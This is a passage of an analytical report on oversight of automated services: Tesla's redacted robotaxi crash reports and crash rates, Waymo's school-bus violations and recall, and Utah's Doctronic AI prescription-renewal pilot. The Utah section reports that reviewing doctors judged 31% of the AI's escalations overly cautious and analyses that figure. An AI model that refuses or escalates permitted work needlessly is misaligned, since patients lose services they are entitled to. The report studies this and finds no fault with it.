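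Each crash report includes a narrative, a short written account of what happened. It is one of three fields that a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA asks companies to bracket only the words that need protection. Tesla withheld the whole narrative every time. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that every other robotaxi operator, including Waymo and Zoox, published detailed accounts.

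Tesla redacted the crash narratives in the public version of its reports but had to give NHTSA the full text, so the agency could read it, ask questions and open an investigation. Cruise's omission, by contrast, had left NHTSA's own file incomplete. Tesla's redactions kept the narratives from everyone else, including passengers deciding whether to ride. State officials couldn't see them either, because federal law bars NHTSA from sharing confidential business information even with state governments.

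Tesla gave its reasons for keeping crash details confidential in a lawsuit over related records. The Washington Post had sued NHTSA for details of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. In a June 2025 filing, Tesla argued that it "would suffer financial and economic harm" if the details were released, Electrek reported. Rivals could use them to judge how well each software version worked and potentially to count the crashes linked to it, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*.

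That filing is more direct evidence of a commercial motive than anything in the published Cruise record, because Tesla itself gave a financial reason for limiting disclosure. But it is limited evidence about the Austin service, because the crashes in dispute involved software in customers' own cars. Tesla was also protecting its position against competitors, and a company offering free rides could have made the same argument.

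Tesla largely won the dispute over public access to its crash reports. In April 2026 a federal judge held that software versions and crash narratives were confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not persuaded that disclosing the field on operating conditions would cause such harm. A month later, although the ruling did not require it, Tesla dropped its confidentiality claim over the robotaxi narratives and refiled its old reports with the text visible. One plausible explanation is that the secrecy was hurting Tesla, since readers couldn't tell from a count of crashes how many were someone else's fault.

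### What the 17 narratives described

The released narratives cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all of them in Austin and with a safety monitor present. They are Tesla's own accounts, and they fall into four groups:

- In eight crashes another road user ran into the Tesla. Six times it was standing still, as when a pedicab clipped its mirror at a red light or a city bus sideswiped it while turning.
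- In six the self-driving system drove into something: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a parked tow truck and, twice, a curb. One of the curb strikes followed a puncture.
- In two a remote employee was driving.
- In the last a dog ran into the road and hit the car's bumper, then ran away.

Thirteen of the 17 crashes damaged only property, and two others injured nobody. Electrek, which had criticised the redactions for months, concluded that the automated system was not to blame for most of the crashes. It also thought Tesla would have had better press if it had published the crash narratives from the start.

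Readers of the redacted reports would have had difficulty guessing that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025, a car stopped and would not continue, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and someone suffered a minor injury. In January 2026, another remote operator took control of a stationary car and drove it into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had a passenger. Remote staff at other companies typically advise the software and don't drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

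By November 2026, there had been five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. In all five, Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged. In two, it did not mark a remote operator in the form's field for who was driving, so only the narrative showed that a person had been in control. With that narrative redacted, an outsider would have blamed the software for a human driver's mistake and would not have known that the car had got stuck beforehand.

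In the most serious of the 17 crashes, in July 2025, an SUV hit a Tesla from behind while the Tesla was creeping forward at 2 mph, waiting to turn right. Tesla first reported "property damage only" but later changed this to an injury with hospitalisation, as Gioino (2026) noted in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*. According to the narrative released since then, the safety monitor reported pain afterwards and went for a medical evaluation. That would explain the change, because the order requires an update in that situation. While the narrative was secret, Tesla had appeared to be correcting a report that played down the crash. The public data don't show when Tesla learned of the injury, so it is unclear whether it updated the report on time.

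### One crash every 57,000 miles

In February 2026 several news outlets worked out a crash rate for the Austin service. Tesla had reported 14 crashes, and the cars had driven an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January:

800,000 ÷ 14 ≈ 57,000 miles per crash

Gioino compared this with Tesla's own figure for typical drivers, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and found that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. The result depends heavily on which human drivers' crashes are counted. Drivers in the United States have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, but many small crashes go unreported. With an estimate of those included, the rate is about one every 200,000 miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

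| Crashes counted for human drivers | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported only | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Minor collisions, by Tesla's figure | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Police-reported plus estimated unreported | 200,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Estimates of the crash rate for the same Tesla robotaxis on the same Austin roads range from 3.5 to nearly nine times the human rate. The highest estimate is the least fair because it compares Tesla's reports, which include very light contacts, with human crashes serious enough to involve the police. A private driver who reverses into a curb at 2 mph is unlikely to report it. Tesla's released narratives place 15 crashes before the end of January, one more than journalists had counted in February, and in eight of them the Tesla was moving at 4 mph or less.

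The mileage estimate is also uncertain. The 800,000 miles came from extending the November total of 700,000 paid miles by about six weeks. In January, Electrek had used a different estimate to publish a rate of one crash per 55,000 miles. If "paid miles" means miles with a customer on board, the total also leaves out trips the cars made empty, while crashes on those trips still count. At least two of the July crashes happened with no passenger. If the cars drove one empty mile for every two paid ones, they would have covered 1.2 million miles, and the rate would be one crash every 86,000 miles.

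Chance adds to the uncertainty. If the mileage was right and the crashes were independent of one another, 14 crashes in 800,000 miles give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000 miles. Injuries matter more, but only two crashes involved them, so the interval for injury crashes runs from one per 111,000 miles to one per 3.3 million miles. That is too wide to show whether the service was more or less dangerous than an ordinary taxi.

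Some of the errors make Tesla look safer. Its monitors presumably prevented some crashes, so the rate reflects the software and a trained employee together. The $1,000 threshold also excludes some light collisions from Tesla's count. On balance, the supervised cars probably had more minor collisions per mile than human drivers, but nobody outside Tesla can say how many more.

Comparing Tesla with another robotaxi company would avoid some of these problems, because both would report under the same rules. Waymo had reported about 50 incidents in Austin by February 2026, according to EVXL, and Gioino gives its mileage there as 6.34 million through September 2025. The two figures have different end dates, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable rate. Waymo's cars also had no monitors, which complicates a comparison with Tesla.

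NHTSA publishes the data on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, where it warns that it has not adjusted the counts for mileage or fleet size and urges caution in comparing companies. A company with better sensors may report more crashes than a rival simply because it detects more of them.

### Driverless cars and the Cybercab

Tesla's driverless robotaxis covered nearly 2 million miles through September 2026 and had 24 reported crashes, by Motorhead's count. Cars with monitors had another 19, bringing the total since July 2025 to 43. The driverless crashes first appeared in May and ran at three a month through July, then rose to nine in August and fell to six in September.

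Dividing the miles by the crashes gives about one crash every 83,000 miles, compared with one every 57,000 early on. The difference doesn't prove that the cars improved when the monitors left, because the early figure relied on an estimate of paid miles and the later one covers a different fleet that had also begun operating in other cities. Motorhead argues that crashes have recently grown faster than mileage, which would mean the service was getting worse, a trend that an eight-month average could easily hide.

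One of the September reports shows how a customer can change the record. A driverless Tesla carrying two riders in Dallas went over a pothole at about 29 mph near roadworks. One rider later claimed to have sought medical care, and the report lists the event as a minor injury with hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The car's sensors could have registered the jolt, but Tesla could have learned about the medical care only from the rider. Customers had less chance to add such information in the early Austin crashes, since only five of the 17 narratives mention a passenger.

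On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which did not stop the service. The audit examines how Tesla determined that the car met federal safety standards, some of which Tesla may have treated as not applicable.

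Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor, in Austin, Utah, Pennsylvania and Florida. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reported that the driverless crashes happened at about 5 mph or less and that both injury crashes happened in faster tests with a driver. Loynds, however, describes an injury crash in Austin at 5 mph. Tesla at first kept the driverless Cybercabs off the road after 11 p.m., but it lifted that limit and began offering robotaxi rides around the clock.

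NHTSA's order requires Tesla to report each crash but does not set a number of crashes at which a company has to pause. Tesla decides whether to keep the service running unless the agency uses its separate powers over safety defects.

### Confidentiality, lighter reporting and the critics

Tesla's claim that entire crash narratives needed protection was hard to accept, because rivals have published theirs for years and continue to compete. It became harder to accept once Tesla released all 17 robotaxi narratives itself. The best argument for confidentiality is that NHTSA receives the full narrative and can do its job without making it public. If the details would help rivals, publishing them puts the company that recorded the most at a disadvantage. A company that expects competitors to read its reports might also write shorter ones.

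NHTSA's case for lighter reporting is more practical. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the one-day deadline, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Duplicate reports from carmakers, software developers and operators sometimes caused confusion. Fewer minor reports would leave the agency more time for serious crashes. The agency expects the paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, or about 175 hours per company. Requiring companies to report near misses would increase the hours again, perhaps by a lot, because a near miss is much harder to define than a dented bumper.

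NHTSA says it can do without a one-day deadline partly because most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash. That argument looks weak given the Cruise case, in which the company contacted the agency directly but its staff did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked for much more in a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They want companies to disclose miles driven, fleet size, road type and the methods behind any safety claim they make publicly, along with traffic violations, sudden stops and cars that block emergency vehicles. Their main complaint is that Tesla advertises its safety with statistics that nobody can check. Tesla counts a crash against its driver-assistance software only if the software was active within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. Drivers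 often take over just before a collision, so the shorter window could leave out crashes that the software helped to cause.

NHTSA had already answered most of this in May. It said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for an agency deciding which crashes to look into, but less helpful to a passenger, or to a city deciding how to respond to a growing fleet, because an investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong.

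The senators also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact its reports of driver-assistance crashes, given that the agency's chief counsel can reject a confidentiality claim. The April court ruling gives NHTSA a fair defence for allowing this. Tesla has not changed its position on those reports as it did on the robotaxi narratives. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, writes that in October 2026 Tesla's report on a car that crossed a highway median and killed a man confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but remained redacted. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deaths in similarly redacted federal records.

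The current order expires in April 2028. NHTSA plans to write it into permanent regulations, which would give both sides another chance to argue over mileage and near misses.

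## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin repeatedly recorded Waymo's robotaxis driving past while children were getting on or off, which is illegal in every US state. The cars hit nobody, so the federal crash-reporting order did not cover these events. Waymo found and fixed a software fault but refused the school district's requests to keep its cars off the road during school travel hours.

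Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, was driving about two million miles a week by October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The local newspaper Community Impact reported that Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in five areas and was about to launch in five more cities. Although it was no longer a small pilot, Waymo had to decide, like the operator of a paid pilot, whether to keep carrying paying riders while it repaired a known fault.

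### From the Atlanta video to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It paused, then drove around the front of the bus and past the extended stop arm on the far side while students were getting off. A phone video spread widely, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo said the bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign weren't visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

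The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had been recording similar violations since August. By 29 October it had recorded 12, and its lawyer wrote to Waymo asking for $2,100 in fines and immediate action. The next day, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a software fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

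The fault was a side effect of a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo designs its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include school buses. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The fix ranked waiting for the bus above getting out of its way.

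Waymo told the district on 5 November, the day installation began, that it had updated its software to address the problem. Its cars committed five more violations by 14 November. In one, a car stopped for a student, then drove on while the student was still in the road. On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025).

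The five violations happened before Waymo had finished installing the fix, so some of the cars may still have had the old software, but the district took them as proof that the fix had failed. The case for a pause was stronger before 17 November, because Waymo then knew the cause and knew that part of its fleet still had the fault. By the time the district asked for a pause, Waymo could answer that it had updated every car.

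An incident 11 days later, on 1 December, undercut that answer. The district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that a Waymo had passed a stopped school bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, had already asked Waymo on 24 November, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had paused operations during school hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall.

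The district showed Waymo the new violation on 4 December and asked again for a pause. Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations", a district spokesperson told Community Impact. The next day Waymo announced a recall but said it would not suspend service, because it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but took none off the road, since Waymo owned them all and had already updated them.

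That month Waymo also spent four hours testing two cars with seven of the district's buses (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The violations continued, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists new ones on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a company's remedy worked. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

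### Why the counts differ

| Date of count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 12 | Violations in Austin since August |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | The same, through 14 November |
| 10 December 2025 | 12 | Citations that Waymo traced to the software fault |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Violations in Austin since August |
| Late January 2026 | 9 | Violations in Atlanta since May 2025 |
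| Early March 2026 | 25 | Tickets in Austin since August |
| November 2026 | 8 | Austin citations listed in NHTSA's recall query |

The Austin figures are consistent. The district recorded 19 violations by mid-November, one on 1 December, three later that month and one on 12 January, for a total of 24. Federal investigators also list an event on 14 January, which is probably the 25th ticket that Texas Tribune (2026) reported. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story on the recall query carried by Claims Journal, still gave the figure as 19 a year later, which matches the district's letter of November 2025. It also gave six violations for Atlanta, where Education Week (2026) had reported nine in January.

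Waymo's figure of 12 is lower because it includes only citations that Waymo linked to the fault it had found, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. The district had 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo had not established. The faulty release did not reach most cars until mid-September, too late to explain the first violations that Austin's cameras recorded, in the first week of school in August, or Atlanta's first case, in May. Some of the Austin videos also show cars driving past the first stop arm before braking, whereas the recall describes cars that slowed or stopped properly and then set off too soon. Waymo had probably fixed only one of several causes.

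NHTSA's total is harder to interpret because the agency keeps it confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. If NHTSA included all 19 early Austin violations, it must know of at least 20 later incidents, but by early March Austin had issued only six tickets for the period after the fix. The rest could have come from Waymo's records or from other cities. NHTSA had asked Waymo for a wider range of events than the district tickets covered, including cases where a bus was only starting to extend its stop arm.

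Most of the incidents came after the fix, but this doesn't mean the cars got worse, because NHTSA had almost a year of driving to examine after 17 November 2025 and the fault had been widespread for only about two months before then. In Austin, the district counted 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. The six later tickets average about 0.4 a week through early March, or slightly more excluding school holidays. The fix seems to have prevented most violations there.

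### The remote worker who answered "No"

A Waymo car that is unsure what to do can ask a remote worker for advice, but the software keeps driving.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo then sent a worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car went by, the worker replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo also passed the bus.

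The trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its story *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB had not yet determined a cause. The worker answered a question about the bus incorrectly, but Waymo's software made the decision to drive based on that answer. The NTSB does not describe what the worker could see or how certain the car's detection of the flashing lights was.

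If Waymo classes the event as human error, the obvious remedy is better training, and the event is not evidence of whether the November update worked. Classing it as a software failure raises the questions of why the car needed help to recognise a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms, and why one mistaken reply was enough to undo a correct decision to stop. Both descriptions are partly right, and it makes more sense to treat the car and its remote worker as one system that failed. Otherwise an operator could report fewer software errors while its cars passed just as many stopped buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) takes this approach, defining the system under investigation to include parts "on or off the vehicle".

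### Who recorded the violations

Most of the Austin record exists because the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch human drivers. The cameras send footage to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff pick out likely offences. District police then review each case and send a ticket to the car's registered owner. Waymo therefore had no say in whether an event counted as a violation. It also learned of each violation quickly. The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told the Texas Tribune that Waymo paid every ticket on time.

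Waymo found some of the problem itself. On 22 September its monitoring detected what Waymo calls the first known event caused by the fault, which did not lead to a ticket. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped school buses more often and traced the cause. But when NHTSA opened its investigation that month, the agency's file contained one incident, from the news, and no reports from Waymo or complaints from the public.

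Paying customers do not appear to have contributed much to recording these failures. None of the known reports came from a rider, and the car in the January event was empty. A rider whose car passes a stopped school bus may not notice, or may have little reason to complain about a shorter trip. In the earlier model, p was close to 1 in Austin because of the school district's cameras rather than Waymo's customers. It could be much lower in a city whose buses have no cameras.

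Waymo's handling of a collision shows how much reporting depends on whether a car hits someone or something. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that crash rates also miss robotaxis that block ambulances. Austin keeps a broader list, which by March 2026 contained 230 problems with self-driving cars, including near misses and ignored police signals.

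NHTSA's investigation and Waymo's recall put the school bus fault in the federal record, but that process started with a video someone happened to take in Atlanta.

### Waymo's safety record

The best outside evidence in Waymo's favour comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers. Its 2026 study compared 50 million miles of Waymo driving in four cities from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and it had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*.

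| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The Austin result is based on too little driving to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers there. The researchers also warned that about half of all crashes are never reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The study's lead author, Eric Teoh, said current data collection was not good enough for continuously monitoring a large expansion. The study ends in 2024, before Waymo released the software with the school bus fault.

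Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, made the same claim about pedestrians when he spoke of "twelve times fewer" injury crashes.

Waymo has also filed recalls when nobody was hurt, including an earlier one in 2025 after collisions with chains and gates (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*). In the school bus recall, Waymo gave a dated account of when it learned of the fault and which committees acted. Cruise volunteered less information after its crash.

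In November 2026 Waymo said it had received no school bus citations since March. If so, that is an improvement on the previous autumn. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket, particularly where buses have no cameras. The claim is most informative about Austin, where every bus has cameras.

### Whether a low crash rate justified continuing

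If Waymo had stopped running in Austin during school travel hours, many of its riders would have gone by car with human drivers instead. Evidence from other cities suggests that human drivers crash more than Waymo's vehicles do. They also often pass stopped school buses. By January, Austin's cameras had led to more than 7,000 tickets that school year, 24 of them to Waymo. Of the six vehicles that passed one stopped school bus on 12 January, five were ordinary passenger cars.

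Any single illegal pass is also very unlikely to kill a child. NHTSA counts 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses nationwide from 2014 to 2023. Austin alone records about 7,000 illegal passes a year, or 70,000 in a decade. Even if there were no illegal passes anywhere else, there would be less than one death for every 1,900 passes, so the true risk must be far lower. Waymo also says its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. It was therefore reasonable for Waymo to judge that the danger was small. Its record of no collisions adds little support, because with only 25 passes, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision is still about 11% per pass.

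But an average over all driving isn't enough to decide what to do about one known fault. Waymo could have stopped only during school travel hours and kept its safety benefits for the rest of the day, or looked for a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets where buses stop. The argument that a pause would put people at greater risk is also weakest in Austin, the one city where the insurance institute found no advantage.

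It also matters that riders get the convenience of the service while children crossing the road, who never agreed to take part, bear the risk. And the law doesn't allow even a driver with a good record to pass a stopped school bus. Waymo seemed to accept some of this. Its product director, Vishay Nihalani, told ABC News that people shouldn't expect perfection but also that "just operating safely isn't enough", Good Morning America reported.

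Pickford also objected that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, while Waymo's cars "were not learning". The comparison is unfair in one way, because a fleet passes far more school buses than one driver does. A fair test would divide violations by the number of times a car met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in December 2025. Without it, outsiders can't check Waymo's claim that its cars had become better than human drivers around school buses.

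On balance, the low crash rate was a good reason not to ground the whole fleet, but it did not justify rejecting every restriction in Austin, especially after 1 December, when Waymo knew that a fully updated car had passed a stopped school bus.

### Whether revenue explains the refusal

Waymo gave safety reasons for refusing to pause, and no published letter or filing shows anyone at the company weighing lost fares against the risk to children. The evidence for a financial motive is the timing of the request and Waymo's incentive to refuse it. The district wanted the cars off the road for more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours. It asked just as Waymo was preparing to open in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami and Orlando, where other school districts might have made the same request.

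Waymo was also free to refuse a pause. Texas had barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017, and the state's authorisation rules did not take effect until May 2026. NHTSA asked about a pause but did not order one. The school district could only write tickets, and 25 tickets at $300 each came to $7,500.

Waymo's conduct in 2026 is evidence against the idea that revenue alone determines how a company responds to failures. When its cars had trouble with construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to another of its recall reports to NHTSA (Waymo, 2026). It began to lift that restriction on 25 June. When it found that its cars might drive into floodwater, it limited service in bad weather before it had developed a permanent fix (NHTSA, 2026). Both decisions presumably reduced its number of paid trips.

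A freeway crash or a flooded road endangers paying riders, whereas a car that passes a stopped school bus mainly endangers children outside the car. Waymo may be quicker to give up revenue to protect its customers than to protect third parties, but three cases are too few to establish that. Another possibility is that Waymo restricts service only while it is looking for a cause or a fix, and in November 2025 it believed it had already found and fixed the school bus fault.

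That explanation no longer works after 1 December. From then on, Waymo justified continuing by saying its cars were better than human drivers, much as Cruise's leaders had cited their overall safety record when they kept their fleet running. Waymo may have sincerely believed this, or the prospect of losing rush-hour service may have made it easier to believe. NHTSA has asked for documents on how Waymo decides to ground cars or restrict service, and those would be the best evidence of its reasons.

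## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

In December 2025 a start-up called Doctronic began using an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions in Utah, a month before the state announced the programme, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. In the first phase a doctor had to approve each renewal before a pharmacy received it, but later phases drop that check. A wrongly approved renewal may be harder to detect than a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus in front of a camera, because the patient may fall ill weeks later and tell a different doctor. Most of the published evidence on the AI's performance comes from doctors working for Doctronic.

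### What Utah agreed to

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which state lawmakers created in 2024, can suspend rules for companies that want to test AI products. Its contract with Doctronic is public under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is labeled a draft, the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025 for a 12-month term.

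Patients can still sue, but the state's licensing division promised not to pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence while its AI renewed prescriptions. It also agreed not to discipline doctors who let the AI renew prescriptions under their names without dealing with the patient. A telehealth rule about keeping medical records and making them available to patients does not apply to the AI, although Doctronic promised to log every decision.

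A patient confirms their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The chatbot checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it sends the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The original list of 192 eligible drugs included antihistamines, birth control pills, antidepressants, blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

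The agreement sets no price for a renewal, but Doctronic charges $4, according to techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (2026). At that price, one renewal for each of the first 250 patients would bring in $1,000, so the fees can't have mattered much during the first phase. The larger prospect is a service that needs few doctors. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician, and a $4 fee can't pay for much of a physician's time. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a passage saying that Doctronic's founders expect the cost of an AI consultation to fall from a few dollars to pennies.

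Each month Doctronic must tell the state how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any "adverse health outcome resulting from a renewal" that it "becomes aware" of. The agreement sets no deadline for reporting these outcomes and doesn't require Doctronic to contact patients after a renewal to ask how they are. Customer surveys, meant to measure satisfaction and collect feedback, begin only in the third phase.

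Suppose the AI renews a woman's blood thinner. A month later she starts taking ibuprofen every day for a sore knee, and in week six she goes to hospital with a stomach bleed. Doctronic may not know about the bleed. Her usual doctor may not know about the renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), although a doctor who checks the pharmacy database can find it. If Doctronic does learn of the bleed, it must decide whether the bleed resulted from the renewal or from the ibuprofen. The duty to report complaints is simpler because it covers every complaint users make to the company.

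### Three phases and no numeric stopping rule

Schedule B of the agreement, which contains Doctronic's proposal, sets out how the doctors' checks change:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

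Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check a 10% sample in the second phase, but Schedule B requires them to review every decision for those 1,000 patients. The Office's director can amend the proposal in writing, so the company may have been describing a planned change. That change would leave about 900 of the 1,000 patients without a doctor's review.

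State officials have also said Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it leaves the first phase. Schedule B names several benchmarks for this, including the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its recommendations that doctors agree with, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It gives no number for any of them, so doctors could disagree with one renewal in five without automatically triggering a pause.

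None of the benchmarks measures harm to patients, though an annual review is supposed to cover clinical outcomes. Several of the benchmarks also measure commercial success. A high approval rate or a short wait could mean that the AI handles simple requests well or that it approves too many requests.

The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. However, Doctronic has a commercial interest in reaching the third phase, and the published text contains no criteria for which results would prevent it from doing so.

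### How a second doctor changed the results

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's own physicians had judged the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed those cases. At least one doctor agreed with the AI in 97% of the recommended renewals.

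The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests. Doctors called 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The table converts the percentages to counts per 100 requests.

| | After the first doctor | After the second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, doctor agreed | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| AI recommended renewal, doctor wanted more information | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| AI escalated, doctor agreed | 19.3 | No second review described |
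| AI escalated, doctor found it overly cautious | 8.7 | No second review described |

The second review cut recorded disagreement over renewals from 9% to 3%, though neither the AI nor its recommendations had changed. Only cases in which a doctor had objected went to a second doctor, and a case counted as agreement if the second doctor agreed with the AI, so the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

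There is a good reason to ask a second doctor. Physicians differ about how much information they need, and a single objection doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. But the same reasoning applies when the first doctor approves a renewal that a stricter colleague would have questioned. Suppose the second doctors had reviewed every recommended renewal and had been as strict overall as the first, objecting to 9%. Both doctors objected in 3% of cases, so each would have objected alone in another 6%:

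3% + 6% + 6% = 15%

At least one doctor would then have questioned 15% of the renewals. The disagreement rate for the same recommendations is therefore 3%, 9% or 15%, depending on who reviews them and how the company counts. The 9% figure is the simplest measure because it uses one doctor's opinion of every recommended renewal.

Escalations seem to have received no second review. The part of the state's data sheet quoted by Marginal Revolution describes one doctor's verdict on each. If second doctors had reversed two-thirds of the "overly cautious" verdicts, as they did with the objections to renewals, the 31% figure would have fallen to about 10%. The published figures use different methods for renewals and escalations, which makes the AI look more cautious, relative to its other errors, than a consistent method would.

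Judged by the first doctors' verdicts, Doctronic's AI was still more useful than automatic approval. It matched the first doctor in about 85 of 100 requests, while a system that approved everything would have matched in about 74, if "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription. But the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before judging it, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

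### Errors that cost sales and errors that cause harm

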